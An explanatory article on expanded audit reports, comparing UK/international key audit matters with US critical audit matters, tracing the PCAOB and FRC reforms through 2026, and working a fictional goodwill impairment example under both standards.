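# Expanded audit reports and critical audit matters

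## The audit report before the reforms and how it came to change

An expanded audit report is a signed statement in which a company's outside auditor gives an opinion on the annual accounts and then describes the parts of the audit that were hardest or mattered most. These parts are called key audit matters (KAMs) under international and UK standards and critical audit matters (CAMs) under the US standard. Audit reports used to contain little besides the opinion. UK auditors began publishing expanded reports in 2013, and auditors of the largest US-listed companies followed in 2019.

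### The audit and its verdict

A company's managers prepare its accounts and have reasons to make them look good, since bonuses and loan terms may depend on the profit figure. Shareholders and lenders cannot inspect the ledgers themselves, so listed companies must hire an outside accounting firm. Its staff test samples of transactions, write to banks to confirm balances and question management's estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. *Auditor Communications*, a paper by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, describes the aim as raising the confidence that users can have in the accounts. Auditors offer "reasonable assurance", which in US standards means a high but not absolute level of assurance.

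Auditors look for material errors, meaning errors whose size or nature could reasonably change a reader's decisions, rather than checking every invoice. A common starting point for the materiality threshold is 5 per cent of pre-tax profit. For a company with a pre-tax profit of £200 million, the auditor might set the threshold near £10 million, and set it lower for items where a small error would still matter to readers, such as directors' pay.

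The company pays the auditor's fee, so its shareholders ultimately bear it. The audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the audit, acts as an intermediary between the shareholders and the auditor. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made this committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling disagreements between the auditor and management (the *In-Depth Guide to Public Company Auditing* reproduces the clause).

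The auditor's opinion takes one of four forms:

- **Unqualified**, or "clean": the auditor finds the accounts fairly stated in all material respects.
- **Qualified**: the accounts are fair except for one identified problem, say the value of the stock in a particular warehouse.
- **Adverse**: the problems run so deep that the accounts as a whole are not fair.
- **Disclaimer**: the auditor gives no opinion, usually for lack of evidence.

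An auditor can also add an emphasis-of-matter paragraph, which points the reader to something already in the accounts, such as a large deal with a related party, without changing the opinion. US auditors must add an explanatory paragraph in some cases, such as when they have substantial doubt that the company can stay in business.

In practice, most of this range does not apply to US-listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, does not accept accounts that carry a qualified or adverse opinion, so a company whose auditor objects has to satisfy the auditor before it files. A clean opinion is therefore the normal outcome and draws attention only when it is missing. It still has value, because the auditor's power to refuse it may already have forced management to make large corrections. But investors don't see those corrections, and the opinion is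 worded the same way whether the auditor demanded many or none.

### What investors did not get to read

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to oversee the audits of public companies. The PCAOB described the old US audit report in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017). The report generally had three paragraphs, in which the auditor identified the accounts, explained in fixed wording what an audit involves, and gave the opinion. This form had barely changed since the 1940s. Auditors could add emphasis paragraphs, but when PCAOB staff reviewed the reports of about 6,350 companies for fiscal year 2014, they found them in roughly 2 per cent of filings.

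The same auditors wrote much more for the audit committee. US standards require them to tell the committee which significant risks they identified, what they think of the company's accounting policies and estimates, which large transactions were unusual, and anything else that matters to oversight of the accounts. So the information investors were asking for mostly existed already, in a document they could not see. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, a US commission on auditors' responsibilities, had complained that an audit of a very large company might take tens of thousands of hours and cost millions of dollars, yet the standard report condensed all of it into a few paragraphs. The PCAOB's chief auditor read that passage aloud in March 2011. Most of the commission's recommendations were not adopted, according to the PCAOB's *Statement on Auditor's Reporting Model Outreach Efforts*.

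No rule stopped auditors from writing more, but the PCAOB explains in the SEC notice that nearly every incentive discouraged it. Companies were used to making disclosures themselves and having the auditor vouch for them, and would probably resist an auditor who volunteered extra material. A remark about one item might look like a partial opinion on it, or a disclaimer, and might give a plaintiff something to quote. The benefit of a fuller report would go largely to people other than the firm that wrote it.

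Research from the period suggests that users valued the audit but did not read the whole standard report. Gray, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptions and misperceptions regarding the unqualified auditor's report*, found this in focus groups with chief financial officers, bankers, analysts, non-professional investors and auditors. None of the groups, including the auditors, was clear about what the report was meant to communicate or how much assurance it gave. Nealon (2012), in a university summary of the work, *Auditor's report needs significant changes*, adds that users looked for two things: whether the opinion was unqualified and whether a Big Four firm had signed it. Users also took silence about fraud to mean that the auditor had tested for it thoroughly. Auditors have to plan their work to catch material misstatements, including fraudulent ones, but this falls well short of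 a thorough search for fraud.

Focus groups can show that a misreading exists but not how common it is. Surveys by the CFA Institute (2011), a professional body for investment analysts, provide figures on its members' views. Seventy-two per cent of respondents called the auditor's report important to their use of the accounts, and 58 per cent wanted more specific information about how the auditor reached the opinion. These figures may be too high, because people who answer a survey about auditor's reports probably care about them more than most. They are also consistent with the focus groups, since a report can be important to someone who only glances at it to check that the verdict is there. One respondent quoted in *Usefulness of Independent Auditors Report Survey Results* (2011) complained of legalised text that was the same for "pretty much every company".

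A second problem, which better wording would not fix, is that an auditor's doubts come in degrees but the opinion has only two values. A company that barely satisfied its auditor gets the same report as one that did so easily. Christensen, Neuman and Rice (2019), in *The Loss of Information Associated with Binary Audit Reports*, looked for evidence of the information this hides in two settings where US auditors make a yes-or-no decision.

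The first setting was the auditor's opinion on internal controls, the company's own checks on its bookkeeping. A company fails if it has a "material weakness". The researchers compared companies that had failed one year and passed the next with companies that had passed both times. The newly passed companies were more likely to later restate that year's accounts. The second setting was going-concern doubt. Companies whose auditors had just withdrawn the doubt went bankrupt more often than companies whose auditors had never raised it. Auditors seem to have known about the remaining risk, because they charged these companies higher fees and took longer to sign. The results held when the researchers matched each company with similar ones.

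This is good evidence that companies with clean audit opinions carry very different levels of risk, and that auditors can distinguish some of those levels. It is weaker evidence that investors lacked this information, because anyone who kept last year's report could see which companies had recently failed to get a clean opinion. Investors could not see from the reports how risk differed among companies that received clean opinions every year, but a comparison based on changes in opinion cannot measure those differences.

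### From France to the PCAOB

France was the first large market to expand the audit report. Its Financial Security Law of August 2003 required auditors to add a "justification of assessments" explaining the accounting choices and estimates they had looked at in forming their opinion. No other large market did the same for the next ten years, although the subject was under discussion. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standards that most countries outside the United States use in some form, helped to commission research in 2006 on how users saw the standard report (IAASB, *Invitation to Comment*, 2012). In 2008 an advisory committee to the US Treasury recommended that the PCAOB consider improving the report and ask investors what they wanted from it.

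Ernst & Young signed a clean opinion on the accounts of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in January 2008, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy that September. Other banks in the United States and Europe also went from a clean opinion to collapse or a government rescue within about a year. A clean opinion is not a forecast, and a bank can publish fair accounts and still lose its funding months later, but this was little comfort to investors. *PCAOB Launches Effort to Revamp Reports on Audited Financial Statements* (2011) quotes James Doty, then chairman of the PCAOB, linking its work on the audit report to concern about whether audits had served investors adequately before and during the financial crisis.

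Between October 2010 and March 2011, PCAOB staff spoke to more than 80 investors, company executives, directors, auditors, regulators and academics. According to the PCAOB, investors said they were tired of surprises. They said they could have asked harder questions about valuation models, concentrated lending, loan-loss allowances and entities kept off the balance sheet if auditors had named the biggest judgments in the banks' accounts. They may be right, but the claim was made in hindsight and assumes that auditors saw those areas as dangerous at the time and would have described them strongly enough to alarm readers.

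Dwyer (2022), in *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports*, notes that the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets UK auditing standards, similarly assumed that more openness about audits would give investors better information. Its revised standard of June 2013 required auditors of the main listed companies to describe the largest risks of material misstatement (the chance that the accounts contain an important error before the audit) and how they had applied materiality and set the scope of their work. The European Union followed in April 2014 with a directive and a regulation covering listed companies, banks and insurers, which took effect in mid-2016. In January 2015 the IAASB issued standards that introduced the term "key audit matter" and applied to listed companies' accounts for years ending on or after 15 December 2016.

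The PCAOB began its reform before the FRC had finished and completed it well after the IAASB. On 21 June 2011 it published a concept release, a document used to gather views before a rule is drafted. It issued a first proposal on 13 August 2013 and a second on 11 May 2016, and had received 491 comment letters by the time it adopted the new standard, AS 3101, on 1 June 2017. The SEC approved the standard that October. Auditors of large accelerated filers, US-listed companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares, had to report CAMs for fiscal years ending on or after 30 June 2019, and auditors of most other companies for years ending on or after 15 December 2020.

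### The options the PCAOB turned down

The PCAOB (2011) issued a concept release with four ideas, which the board could combine. All of them kept the pass/fail opinion. Burns, Fogarty and Gallagher (2011) summarised them for clients of the audit firm Deloitte in *PCAOB Issues Concept Release on Potential Alternatives*.

The mildest option was to clarify the standard wording, for example by explaining "reasonable assurance" and the auditor's responsibility for fraud. Another was to require emphasis paragraphs, in which every auditor would list the most significant matters in the accounts and say where to find them. A third would have had auditors vouch for material outside the accounts, such as parts of Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), the section of a US annual report where managers explain their results.

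The most ambitious option was an "auditor's discussion and analysis", or AD&A. In this narrative supplement, the auditor would have discussed the risks of the audit, the procedures and their results, and the auditor's independence. The auditor might also have given views on management's estimates and choice of accounting policies, and described "close calls" where the auditor had nearly objected.

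Investors wanted the AD&A, or at least the information it would have contained. The CFA Institute asked to keep the pass/fail opinion because it was brief and easy to compare. It also wanted auditors to disclose their materiality levels, the range around each critical estimate, the errors they had found and management had left uncorrected, and the close calls and how each was resolved. It had little preference between an AD&A and emphasis paragraphs for these disclosures. In response to concerns about cost, the institute said that auditors already write up their significant findings in an internal completion document and could publish the same matters in plain English. It also foresaw that fear of lawsuits might quickly turn any new section into boilerplate general enough to fit any company.

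Managements and directors mostly objected, according to PCAOB officials' summary of the comment letters that November, as reported by Hamilton (2011). They argued that investors would be confused if the company and its auditor published competing analyses of the same accounts. Audit committee members also feared that auditors would be less candid with them in private once such conversations routinely became public. The PCAOB later replied, in the SEC notice, that auditors have to tell the committee nearly all of these things anyway, so they would have little room to hold back. That reply addresses whether a topic is raised, but it is harder for a standard to require that people discuss it frankly.

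The audit firms also opposed the AD&A. In June 2011 their US policy body, the Center for Audit Quality (2011), set out the principle that an auditor should never be the original source of information about a company, and warned against making investors sort through "dueling information". It also argued that what auditors tell an audit committee is not suited to investors, because it is prepared for a live discussion with directors who know the background and can ask questions. This is a fair objection to publishing the committee papers as they stand, but a weaker one to a text written for outsiders, which is what the CFA Institute had in mind. The center also said that any new model would have to address liability.

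In September the Center for Audit Quality (2011) then defended standard wording itself. It objected to the word "boilerplate" and pointed out that the opinion sentence can rest on thousands of hours of work. It added that chief executives certify their companies' filings in words that the SEC forbids them to vary, and that investors do not think less of the certificates for that. The comparison is apt, but it does not answer the investors' complaint. Fixed wording can bind the person who signs it without giving readers any information about how one company differs from the next.

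The firms proposed an alternative in which auditors would examine and report on management's discussion of its critical accounting estimates in MD&A, write factual emphasis paragraphs tied to the notes, or do both. According to Hamilton, large and regional firms generally backed this, while small firms generally wanted no additional reporting.

Perhaps the best argument against the AD&A came from a member of the PCAOB, who warned when the concept release appeared that disclosing close calls could weaken the audit opinion. Under the old system, an auditor who disagreed strongly enough with management withheld the clean opinion, and management had to give way. With an AD&A available, the same auditor could sign the opinion and describe the disagreement in it. Investors would learn more about the dispute but might get worse accounts. Nobody could test this, since no AD&A ever appeared, but it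 follows directly from the fact that a clean opinion gets its force from the auditor's power to withhold it.

Board member Dan Goelzer thought, from his reading of the letters, that a broad AD&A would have won a vote among investors. The Board nevertheless rejected the idea in its August 2013 proposal and put critical audit matters in its place, as Davis Polk's *PCAOB Proposes to Change Auditors' Reports* (2013) noted. The Journal of Accountancy reported that Doty called the proposal "a watershed moment" for US auditing, and that another Board member, Steve Harris, was disappointed that investors would get less useful information than he had hoped.

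In the 2017 SEC notice, the PCAOB explained why it had rejected the other options. Auditor reports on parts of MD&A would themselves have used standard wording and would have required new SEC rules. A bare list of matters with cross-references to management's notes would have added too little. Some investors had asked for the auditor's materiality figure, which UK auditors publish, but the Board feared that disclosing it would make audits more predictable to the companies being audited and give too much weight to a number.

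From 2011 onwards, investors had also asked for the auditor's opinion of management's estimates and the quality of its accounting, and some wanted a grade. The Board declined to have auditors call an estimate "conservative" or "aggressive", or grade a set of accounts A or B. It reasoned that auditors would grade inconsistently without an agreed scale, and that the apparent precision of the grades would help plaintiffs in court. US auditors therefore have to tell investors which judgments were especially difficult and how the audit dealt with them, but do not have to say whether management's estimates were cautious or aggressive.

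## What the UK, international and US standards require

Auditors choose KAMs and CAMs in broadly the same way. They start with the matters they have raised with a company's audit committee and narrow these down to the few they will describe publicly. But the standards differ on how to narrow the list, so two equally good auditors could report different matters for the same company.

The rules for KAMs come from ISA 701, one of the IAASB's International Standards on Auditing. The FRC adopts the IAASB's text and adds UK paragraphs, so its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 701 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) contains both the international and UK rules. US auditors follow the PCAOB's *AS 3101*.

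### How auditors choose key audit matters

An auditor applying ISA 701 starts with the matters discussed with "those charged with governance", which in most listed companies means the audit committee. The auditor then selects the matters that required significant attention during the audit. In doing so, the auditor must consider areas with a higher risk of material misstatement, areas where management used a lot of judgment (especially in uncertain estimates), and the effect of major events or transactions during the year. Finally, the auditor decides which of the selected matters were most significant in the audit, and these become the KAMs.

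In the final step, the auditor compares the matters. The guidance lists factors that may be relevant, including how important a matter is to readers, what errors the audit found in that area, how serious any related control weaknesses were, whether the team needed specialists, and whether discussions with the audit committee were long or difficult. There is no maximum number of KAMs, but an auditor with a long list should reconsider whether every item belongs on it.

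A KAM does not have to correspond to a figure in the accounts. The guidance gives the example of a new IT system, which can take up much of the auditor's attention even though the company may not have to mention it in the accounts.

In the UK, the KAMs must include the most significant risks of material misstatement that the auditor identified, including those that most affected the audit strategy and the use of the team's time. In its 2013 standard, the FRC used almost the same words to define the risks that auditors had to describe.

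### How auditors choose critical audit matters

A US auditor selects critical audit matters (CAMs) from the matters it communicated, or was required to communicate, to the audit committee, so it cannot keep a matter out of the report by failing to mention it to the committee. A matter is a CAM if it relates to accounts or disclosures that are material to the financial statements and if it involved especially challenging, subjective or complex auditor judgment.

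The words "relate to" mean that the matter does not have to be material in itself, as the PCAOB explains in the SEC notice. It can be one component of a large account, or it can affect many accounts, as doubt about a company's survival does. Companies and audit firms had asked the Board to require that the matter itself be material. The Board refused because investors would then have received fewer CAMs and less information specific to the audit.

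For the second condition, AS 3101 lists six factors, any one of which may be enough:

- the auditor's assessment of the risk of material misstatement
- the auditor judgment needed in areas where management made significant judgments or estimates
- the nature and timing of significant unusual transactions, and the work they required
- how subjective it was to apply the audit procedures or evaluate their results
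- the effort involved, including any need for specialists or for advice from outside the team
- the nature of the audit evidence

None of these automatically makes a matter a CAM. US auditors must presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue, for example, but revenue becomes a CAM only if auditing it took especially difficult judgment. UK auditors make the same presumption, but under fraud guidance the FRC revised in March 2026, at least one of the fraud matters that required significant attention would ordinarily be a KAM.

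US auditors must report every matter that meets the US condition, whereas the last step of ISA 701 has auditors select the matters that were most significant. If an audit involved eight especially difficult judgments, a US auditor would report all eight, while an auditor under ISA 701 might report only the four that mattered most. Conversely, in a simple audit, a routine estimate that took up most of the team's time but was never especially hard to judge could be a KAM without being a CAM.

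The PCAOB also left out three factors that appear in the ISA 701 guidance. Its 2013 proposal included two of them, the severity of control deficiencies and the errors found by the audit, but the PCAOB dropped both after commenters objected that they would lead auditors to matters that companies do not have to disclose. It declined to add the third, the extent of discussion with the audit committee, partly because auditors and committees might then talk less to keep a matter out of the report. That incentive exists under ISA 701, although discussion is only one of many signs the auditor considers.

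Some critics of the US wording said the choice of CAMs would depend on the auditor's experience, since one auditor may struggle with a judgment that another finds routine. The Board replied that such differences would be informative. This is not very convincing, because a reader who sees a CAM cannot tell whether it reflects a difficult company or an inexperienced auditor.

Concern about lawsuits also influenced the test, because an auditor might be sued for omitting a CAM. The Board thought it had reduced this risk by limiting the pool to audit committee matters, adding the materiality condition and tying the definition to the auditor's judgment. It would not narrow the definition further, and it had no authority to create the legal protection, or safe harbor, that some commenters wanted.

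### What auditors have to write about each matter

For each CAM, AS 3101 requires the auditor to identify the matter, describe the main considerations that made it a CAM, describe how the audit addressed it, and refer to the relevant accounts or disclosures. The requirements for a KAM are nearly the same. The auditor must give each one a subheading, explain why it was among the most significant matters and how the audit addressed it, and refer to any related disclosures.

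Neither the PCAOB nor the IAASB requires auditors to report what they found. The auditor's description of how the audit addressed a matter may cover the general approach, a brief overview of the procedures, an indication of their outcome, key observations, or some combination of these. Describing only the procedures is enough to comply. A working group of the PCAOB's investor advisers thought findings would be the most valuable part of the report to investors. It accepted that reporting them would be hard to mandate and asked the Board to encourage it instead, which the Board did.

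A US auditor must also introduce the CAMs with a set paragraph stating that they do not alter the opinion on the accounts and that the auditor is not giving separate opinions on them. Under ISA 701, the auditor makes a similar statement and should avoid wording that implies a matter remains unresolved. If a problem is serious enough to change the opinion, the auditor must change it, and cannot issue a clean opinion and report the problem as a KAM or CAM instead. At least on paper, this addresses the worry that fuller reports would let auditors describe their disagreements with management instead of settling them.

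The US standard and ISA 701 both discourage auditors from revealing facts the company has not published, known as "original information", but neither forbids it. US auditors are not expected to include such facts unless they need them to explain why they chose a matter or how they dealt with it. The guidance in ISA 701 is similar, and suggests that the auditor first encourage management to publish the information.

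US investors wanted no limit on auditors disclosing original information. Many companies and audit firms still objected to auditors being its source, and some warned that publishing it would breach client confidentiality. The PCAOB pointed out that auditors already have to disclose doubts about a company's survival, even if management has not. It also considered that duties under federal law override confidentiality rules.

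US auditors must show the audit committee a draft of the report, so if the draft includes a fact the company hasn't published, management can disclose it first in its own words. The PCAOB counted this as an indirect benefit of the standard.

### Scope, exemptions and records

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 700 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) requires KAMs in the audit reports of UK listed companies, other public interest entities (chiefly banks and insurers), and any other company that reports against the UK Corporate Governance Code, a set of principles for how boards should run companies.

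| | ISA 701 | UK additions | AS 3101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Publicly traded companies | Other public interest entities; companies that report against the Code | Most companies audited under PCAOB standards |
| **Who is exempt** | Other companies, unless the law requires KAMs or the auditor chooses to report them | No further exemptions | Brokers and dealers, most investment companies, employee stock and savings plans, emerging growth companies (newer companies with lighter duties) |
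| **Can the auditor report no matters?** | Yes, with a statement, but this should be rare | Not for public interest entities | Yes, with a statement, but most audits should have at least one |
| **Can the auditor withhold a matter?** | If the law forbids disclosure or, extremely rarely, if the harm would outweigh the public benefit | No harm exception for public interest entities | No equivalent exception |
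| **Years covered** | Current year | Current year | Current year; earlier years optional |
| **Decisions to document** | Each matter that required significant attention | Same | Each audit committee matter that relates to material accounts or disclosures |

The harm exception in ISA 701 is narrow. It does not apply if the company has already published information about the matter, and the auditor must assess the harm rather than rely on management's objections alone. The legal exception applies where the law prohibits disclosure, for example because publicity might prejudice a money-laundering investigation.

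US auditors must document more of their decisions about which matters to report than auditors following the international standard. Suppose an auditor raised 20 matters with the audit committee, 15 of them related to material accounts, and 6 required significant attention. ISA 701 would require a written reason for including or leaving out each of the 6, while AS 3101 would require one for each of the 15. Some commenters told the PCAOB that this would add cost mainly for the benefit of its own inspectors. The Board answered that a single sentence might be enough in clear cases, and that the record would help the second partner who reviews each audit. Inspectors have a good reason to want the record, since a published report doesn't show which matters the auditor considered and left out.

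### What UK auditors have to add

UK auditors must publish the materiality threshold for the accounts as a whole and explain the main judgments behind it. They must do the same for performance materiality, a lower figure they use to plan their tests so that several small errors do not add up to a material one. An auditor with a threshold of £10 million might set performance materiality at £7 million.

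The report must also give an overview of the audit's scope, including how the materiality figures influenced it and how the work addressed the main risks. For a group with subsidiaries in many countries, the auditor might explain which ones the team examined closely and how far it directed the work of local auditors.

Key observations go further beyond the US standard than any other addition. In them, the auditor gives a conclusion about a key audit matter or indicates the outcome of the audit procedures. Until the 2026 revisions take effect, the FRC requires them only for public interest entities.

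### A goodwill valuation under both tests

A fictional food group listed in London and New York has a pre-tax profit of £200 million and a materiality threshold of £10 million. Some years ago it bought a frozen-food business for £400 million more than the value of the business's identifiable assets, and it carries this excess on its balance sheet as goodwill. Each year management has to check that the division is still worth at least its book value of £900 million, including the goodwill. If it is worth less, the group must write off the difference as an impairment.

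Management expects the division to produce £60 million of cash next year, growing by 2 per cent a year indefinitely, and discounts future cash at 8 per cent a year. The present value is 60 / (0.08 − 0.02), or £1,000 million, which appears to exceed the division's carrying amount by £100 million. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, the value would fall to about £857 million and the group would have to write off £43 million. A rise of one percentage point in the discount rate, which nobody can observe directly, would therefore reduce the year's profit by more than a fifth.

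The auditor has told the audit committee that the goodwill is a significant risk, so it is a candidate under both standards. Under ISA 701, it required significant attention because the estimate is uncertain and depends on management's judgment. The auditor then compares it with the other matters, such as supermarket rebates and pension liabilities. Goodwill took the most time from senior staff and needed valuation specialists, so it is a key audit matter.

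The goodwill is also a CAM under AS 3101. At £400 million it is clearly a material account, and assessing the discount rate took subjective judgment and specialist help. In the SEC notice, the PCAOB uses goodwill to show that a matter can be a CAM even when there has been no impairment.

The US report might then contain the following.

> **Illustration, US form (fictional company)**
>
> *Goodwill of the frozen-food division (Note 14)*
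>
> The group carries goodwill of £400 million for its frozen-food division. Management tested it for impairment by discounting the division's forecast cash flows to present value, and recorded no impairment. We identified this valuation as a critical audit matter because it is sensitive to the discount rate and long-term growth rate. Evaluating these assumptions required especially subjective judgment and the help of valuation specialists. We tested the group's controls over the forecasts and compared past forecasts with actual results. With our specialists, we developed an independent range of discount rates and compared management's rate with that range.

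The UK report might cover the same work in this way.

> **Illustration, UK form (fictional company)**
>
> *Goodwill of the frozen-food division (Note 14)*
>
> **Why this was a key audit matter.** The valuation of this £400 million of goodwill was one of the most significant risks of material misstatement we identified. It depends on management's forecasts and discount rate.
>
> **How we addressed it.** We tested controls over the forecasts, compared past forecasts with actual results, and developed an independent range of discount rates with our valuation specialists.
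>
> **Key observations.** We consider management's discount rate of 8.0 per cent reasonable. It is in the lower part of our range of 7.8 to 8.6 per cent. At 8.6 per cent, the division's value would exceed its carrying amount by about £9 million, compared with £100 million in management's calculation.

Investors can tell from the US paragraph that the auditor compared management's rate with an independent range, but not where in the range it fell. They can see from the UK paragraph that the rate was on the favourable side, and that most of the apparent margin would disappear if the rate were at the other end of the range. A US auditor could add the same observation voluntarily.

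FRC guidance allows auditors to say where management's estimate falls within the auditors' own range, but they should not give the impression that management is biased or that its other estimates lean the same way. If the group had not published its £100 million margin, the UK auditor would probably press it to do so in Note 14 before mentioning the figure.

### Matters that fail the US test

Suppose a former supplier is suing the same group for £300 million. The group's lawyers consider a loss remote, and the accounting rules do not require the group to record or disclose the claim. The auditor spends weeks on the legal advice and discusses it at length with the audit committee. The claim cannot be a CAM, however difficult the judgment was, because it does not relate to any account or disclosure in the financial statements.

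The PCAOB treats some control weaknesses in the same way. If one sales manager can both approve customers' credit and alter the sales records, for example, the auditor may class this as a significant deficiency, which is serious enough to report to the audit committee but less severe than a material weakness. US companies do not have to disclose such a finding, so it cannot be a CAM by itself. But if it made revenue especially hard to audit, the auditor could describe the problem within a CAM about revenue, without having to call it a significant deficiency.

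The PCAOB kept the materiality condition, although some investors asked it to remove it. They argued that many frauds and accounting failures began with amounts too small to be material and grew over time, so the test would exclude them when a warning would be most useful. Companies and audit firms replied that existing rules already determine what a company must disclose, and that without the condition auditors would in effect be lowering the threshold for disclosure.

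The investors' argument is stronger for control weaknesses than for remote legal claims. A weakness like the sales manager's can let small errors accumulate for years, whereas a claim that really is remote will usually fail, and publicity might help the claimant.

Under ISA 701, either matter could in principle be a KAM, because the standard does not require a link to a material account. But the FRC's *Enhanced Auditor Reporting* (2026), a statement on its latest consultation, cites the FRC's own reviews of KAMs as showing that auditors very rarely treated significant control deficiencies as KAMs. The FRC has now written a separate rule for these deficiencies.

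### The UK revisions of 2026

The FRC consulted from October 2025 to 16 January 2026 on changes to three standards, and published the final versions on 24 June. ISA (UK) 700 covers the opinion and the form of the report, ISA (UK) 701 covers KAMs, and ISA (UK) 720 covers the auditor's duty to read the rest of the annual report for inconsistencies with the accounts. In its announcement, the FRC (2026) said that auditor's reports had become increasingly long and were often full of boilerplate, and that it wanted them to be shorter and more useful to investors.

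It received 27 responses: 14 from audit firms, 5 from professional bodies, 5 from investors and their representatives, and 3 from others. Not every respondent answered every question.

| Proposal | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key observations for all KAMs | 17 | 3 | Adopted, where relevant to users |
| Describe how the company's controls affected the audit | 17 | 9 | Adopted, with some guidance removed |
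| Report the most serious control deficiencies | 10 (some only in part) | 16 | Adopted, with a redefined threshold |
| Remove statements that the auditor has nothing to report | 24 | 0 | Adopted |

**Key observations.** Only five respondents were investors, so at least 12 of the 17 supporters must have been audit firms, professional bodies or other groups. Their support contrasts with US firms' resistance to fuller reporting in 2011, although UK firms had already been writing key observations for public interest entities for years.

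The FRC's consultation document, *Enhancing Auditor's Reports* (2025), proposed requiring key observations "whenever it is possible". Respondents warned that this would produce more boilerplate and make important points harder to find. Several also disliked draft guidance that would have had auditors state when they had no observation to make.

The FRC changed the wording to "where relevant" and left out the guidance on stating that there was no observation. Auditors now decide whether an observation would be relevant to users, and can omit it if not. In the final text, the FRC also recognises that many KAMs depend on a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether management chose an acceptable accounting method, and that there may be nothing useful to add about it. The change should prevent some empty statements, but a cautious auditor could also use it to leave out an awkward observation.

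The draft would also have required auditors to publish their views on significant aspects of the company's accounting practices. Some respondents objected, as US audit committee members had in 2011, that publication could make auditors' private discussions less open. Others thought ranges of reasonable estimates might confuse readers. The FRC replied that private communications already form the basis for KAMs, and that auditors may assume readers understand that estimates are uncertain. Still, it let auditors choose whether to base a key observation on these views.

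Investors were more enthusiastic. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund and had about £79 billion invested in the UK in mid-2025, supported the changes to KAMs in *UK FRC's Consultation on Auditor Reporting Standards* (2026). NBIM particularly welcomed the proposals on key observations.

The revised guidance also suggests a way for UK auditors to describe something similar to the "close calls" that US investors asked for in 2011. An auditor may tell readers that a KAM took far more work than planned for reasons within the company's control. Examples include a material misstatement that the auditor found, or a change that management made to its accounting after the auditor challenged it. This disclosure is voluntary, and earlier guidance did not suggest it.

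**Internal controls.** Auditors can gain assurance about a figure by testing the company's controls over it, such as a system that blocks payments without a matching order, or by checking the transactions directly. Investors have often asked how much auditors rely on each method, since an auditor who relies heavily on the controls presumably found them reliable. For companies that report against the Corporate Governance Code, auditors will now have to describe how the controls affected the audit.

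Opponents expected boilerplate and thought readers would misunderstand both the choice of approach and the extent of the auditor's responsibility for controls. The FRC answered that an explanation should reduce such misunderstandings. But it dropped guidance suggesting that auditors explain why they had not relied on controls, after some firms pointed out that modern testing does not always divide neatly into the two approaches.

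The same auditors must also consider whether to publish any of the significant deficiencies they reported to the audit committee. This was the only proposal in the table that most respondents opposed. Audit firms said they could already report a deficiency as a KAM, but the FRC replied that it had found they almost never did. Many respondents also said the draft threshold, "highly material", was poorly defined. The FRC replaced it with two considerations: whether the deficiency had a significant and pervasive effect on the auditor's assessment of risk or response to it, and whether it is relevant to users. A deficiency that the company fixed before the year-end would probably not be relevant to them. The FRC does not expect auditors to report many deficiencies.

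The hardest objection to answer seems to be that readers may take the absence of a reported deficiency as a sign that the controls are sound. The FRC responded that nobody could reasonably interpret the requirement as assurance over controls. That may be correct as a reading of the standard, but users in the focus groups described earlier had taken an auditor's silence about fraud as evidence of a thorough search for it. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) likewise warns in *Revised auditor reporting standards* that the new disclosures on controls could be misunderstood.

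**Standard text.** Company law requires UK auditors to report certain problems, such as management's failure to give them the information they needed. Auditors have had to list these duties in every report and state when they had nothing to report. Under the revised ISA (UK) 700, they will mention these matters only when there is a problem. They can also refer readers to the FRC's website for a fuller description of an auditor's general responsibilities.

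Most reports will also lose the passage on how far the audit was capable of detecting irregularities, including fraud. The FRC acknowledges that this passage was widely criticised as boilerplate, but it will stay in reports that contain KAMs, partly because the law requires it for public interest entities and partly because some investors wanted to keep it. Listed companies' reports will therefore lose some standard text but gain material on controls and, in some cases, more key observations, so they may not be any shorter.

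The changes to ISA (UK) 720 are mostly technical. They end the distinction between information the auditor must report on by law and the rest of the annual report. Respondents feared the draft would force auditors to look into matters well beyond the audit, such as a company's voluntary sustainability reporting. The FRC restored wording that limits the duty to what auditors learn during the audit.

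The FRC predicted in its consultation document that its changes to the audit reports of listed and similar companies would add no cost. Audit firms, professional bodies and some companies disagreed, expecting more senior staff time and more arguments with management over wording. The FRC now accepts that there will be limited extra costs, but maintains that auditors will not have to do more audit work. It expects additional discussions only where the auditor and management differ significantly, and says that investors stand to learn most from these cases. It has promised to review the effects once the changes are in use.

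The revised standards apply to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, although auditors may adopt them earlier. If a company's financial year matches the calendar year, the first audit report that must follow them will cover its 2027 accounts and will normally appear in early 2028.

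## What auditors write in the new reports

An auditor may comply with the standards whether they name a single matter in wording that would suit any company in the industry or name six and give figures for each. Regulators and data firms have tried to find out which kind of report investors get, mostly by counting the matters and checking how much of the text is specific to one company.

### The first UK reports

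FRC staff first examined 153 reports from the first year of the UK rules, covering 44 per cent of the largest listed companies. The FRC (2015) said that many auditors had made "quite radical changes" that went beyond its requirements. Auditors named between one and ten risks of material misstatement per report, according to slides from an FRC talk (FRC, 2016). The average was higher for the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies, and auditors of oil, gas and telecoms companies named the most.

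The reviewers sorted the risks into granular and generic to measure how specific the reports were, and classed 61 per cent of the sample as granular. An invented example of a generic risk is "Revenue may be recorded in the wrong period". In a granular version, the auditor might explain that the company ships a fifth of its annual sales in the last week of December and that customers abroad do not own the goods until they arrive. Some auditors also listed the risk that managers override the company's controls. Auditing standards treat that risk as present in every company, so investors learn nothing about a particular company from seeing it listed.

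The sorting depended on the reviewers' judgment, and the FRC was assessing its own reform. But it classed well over a third of the sample as generic, so it doesn't seem to have been very lenient.

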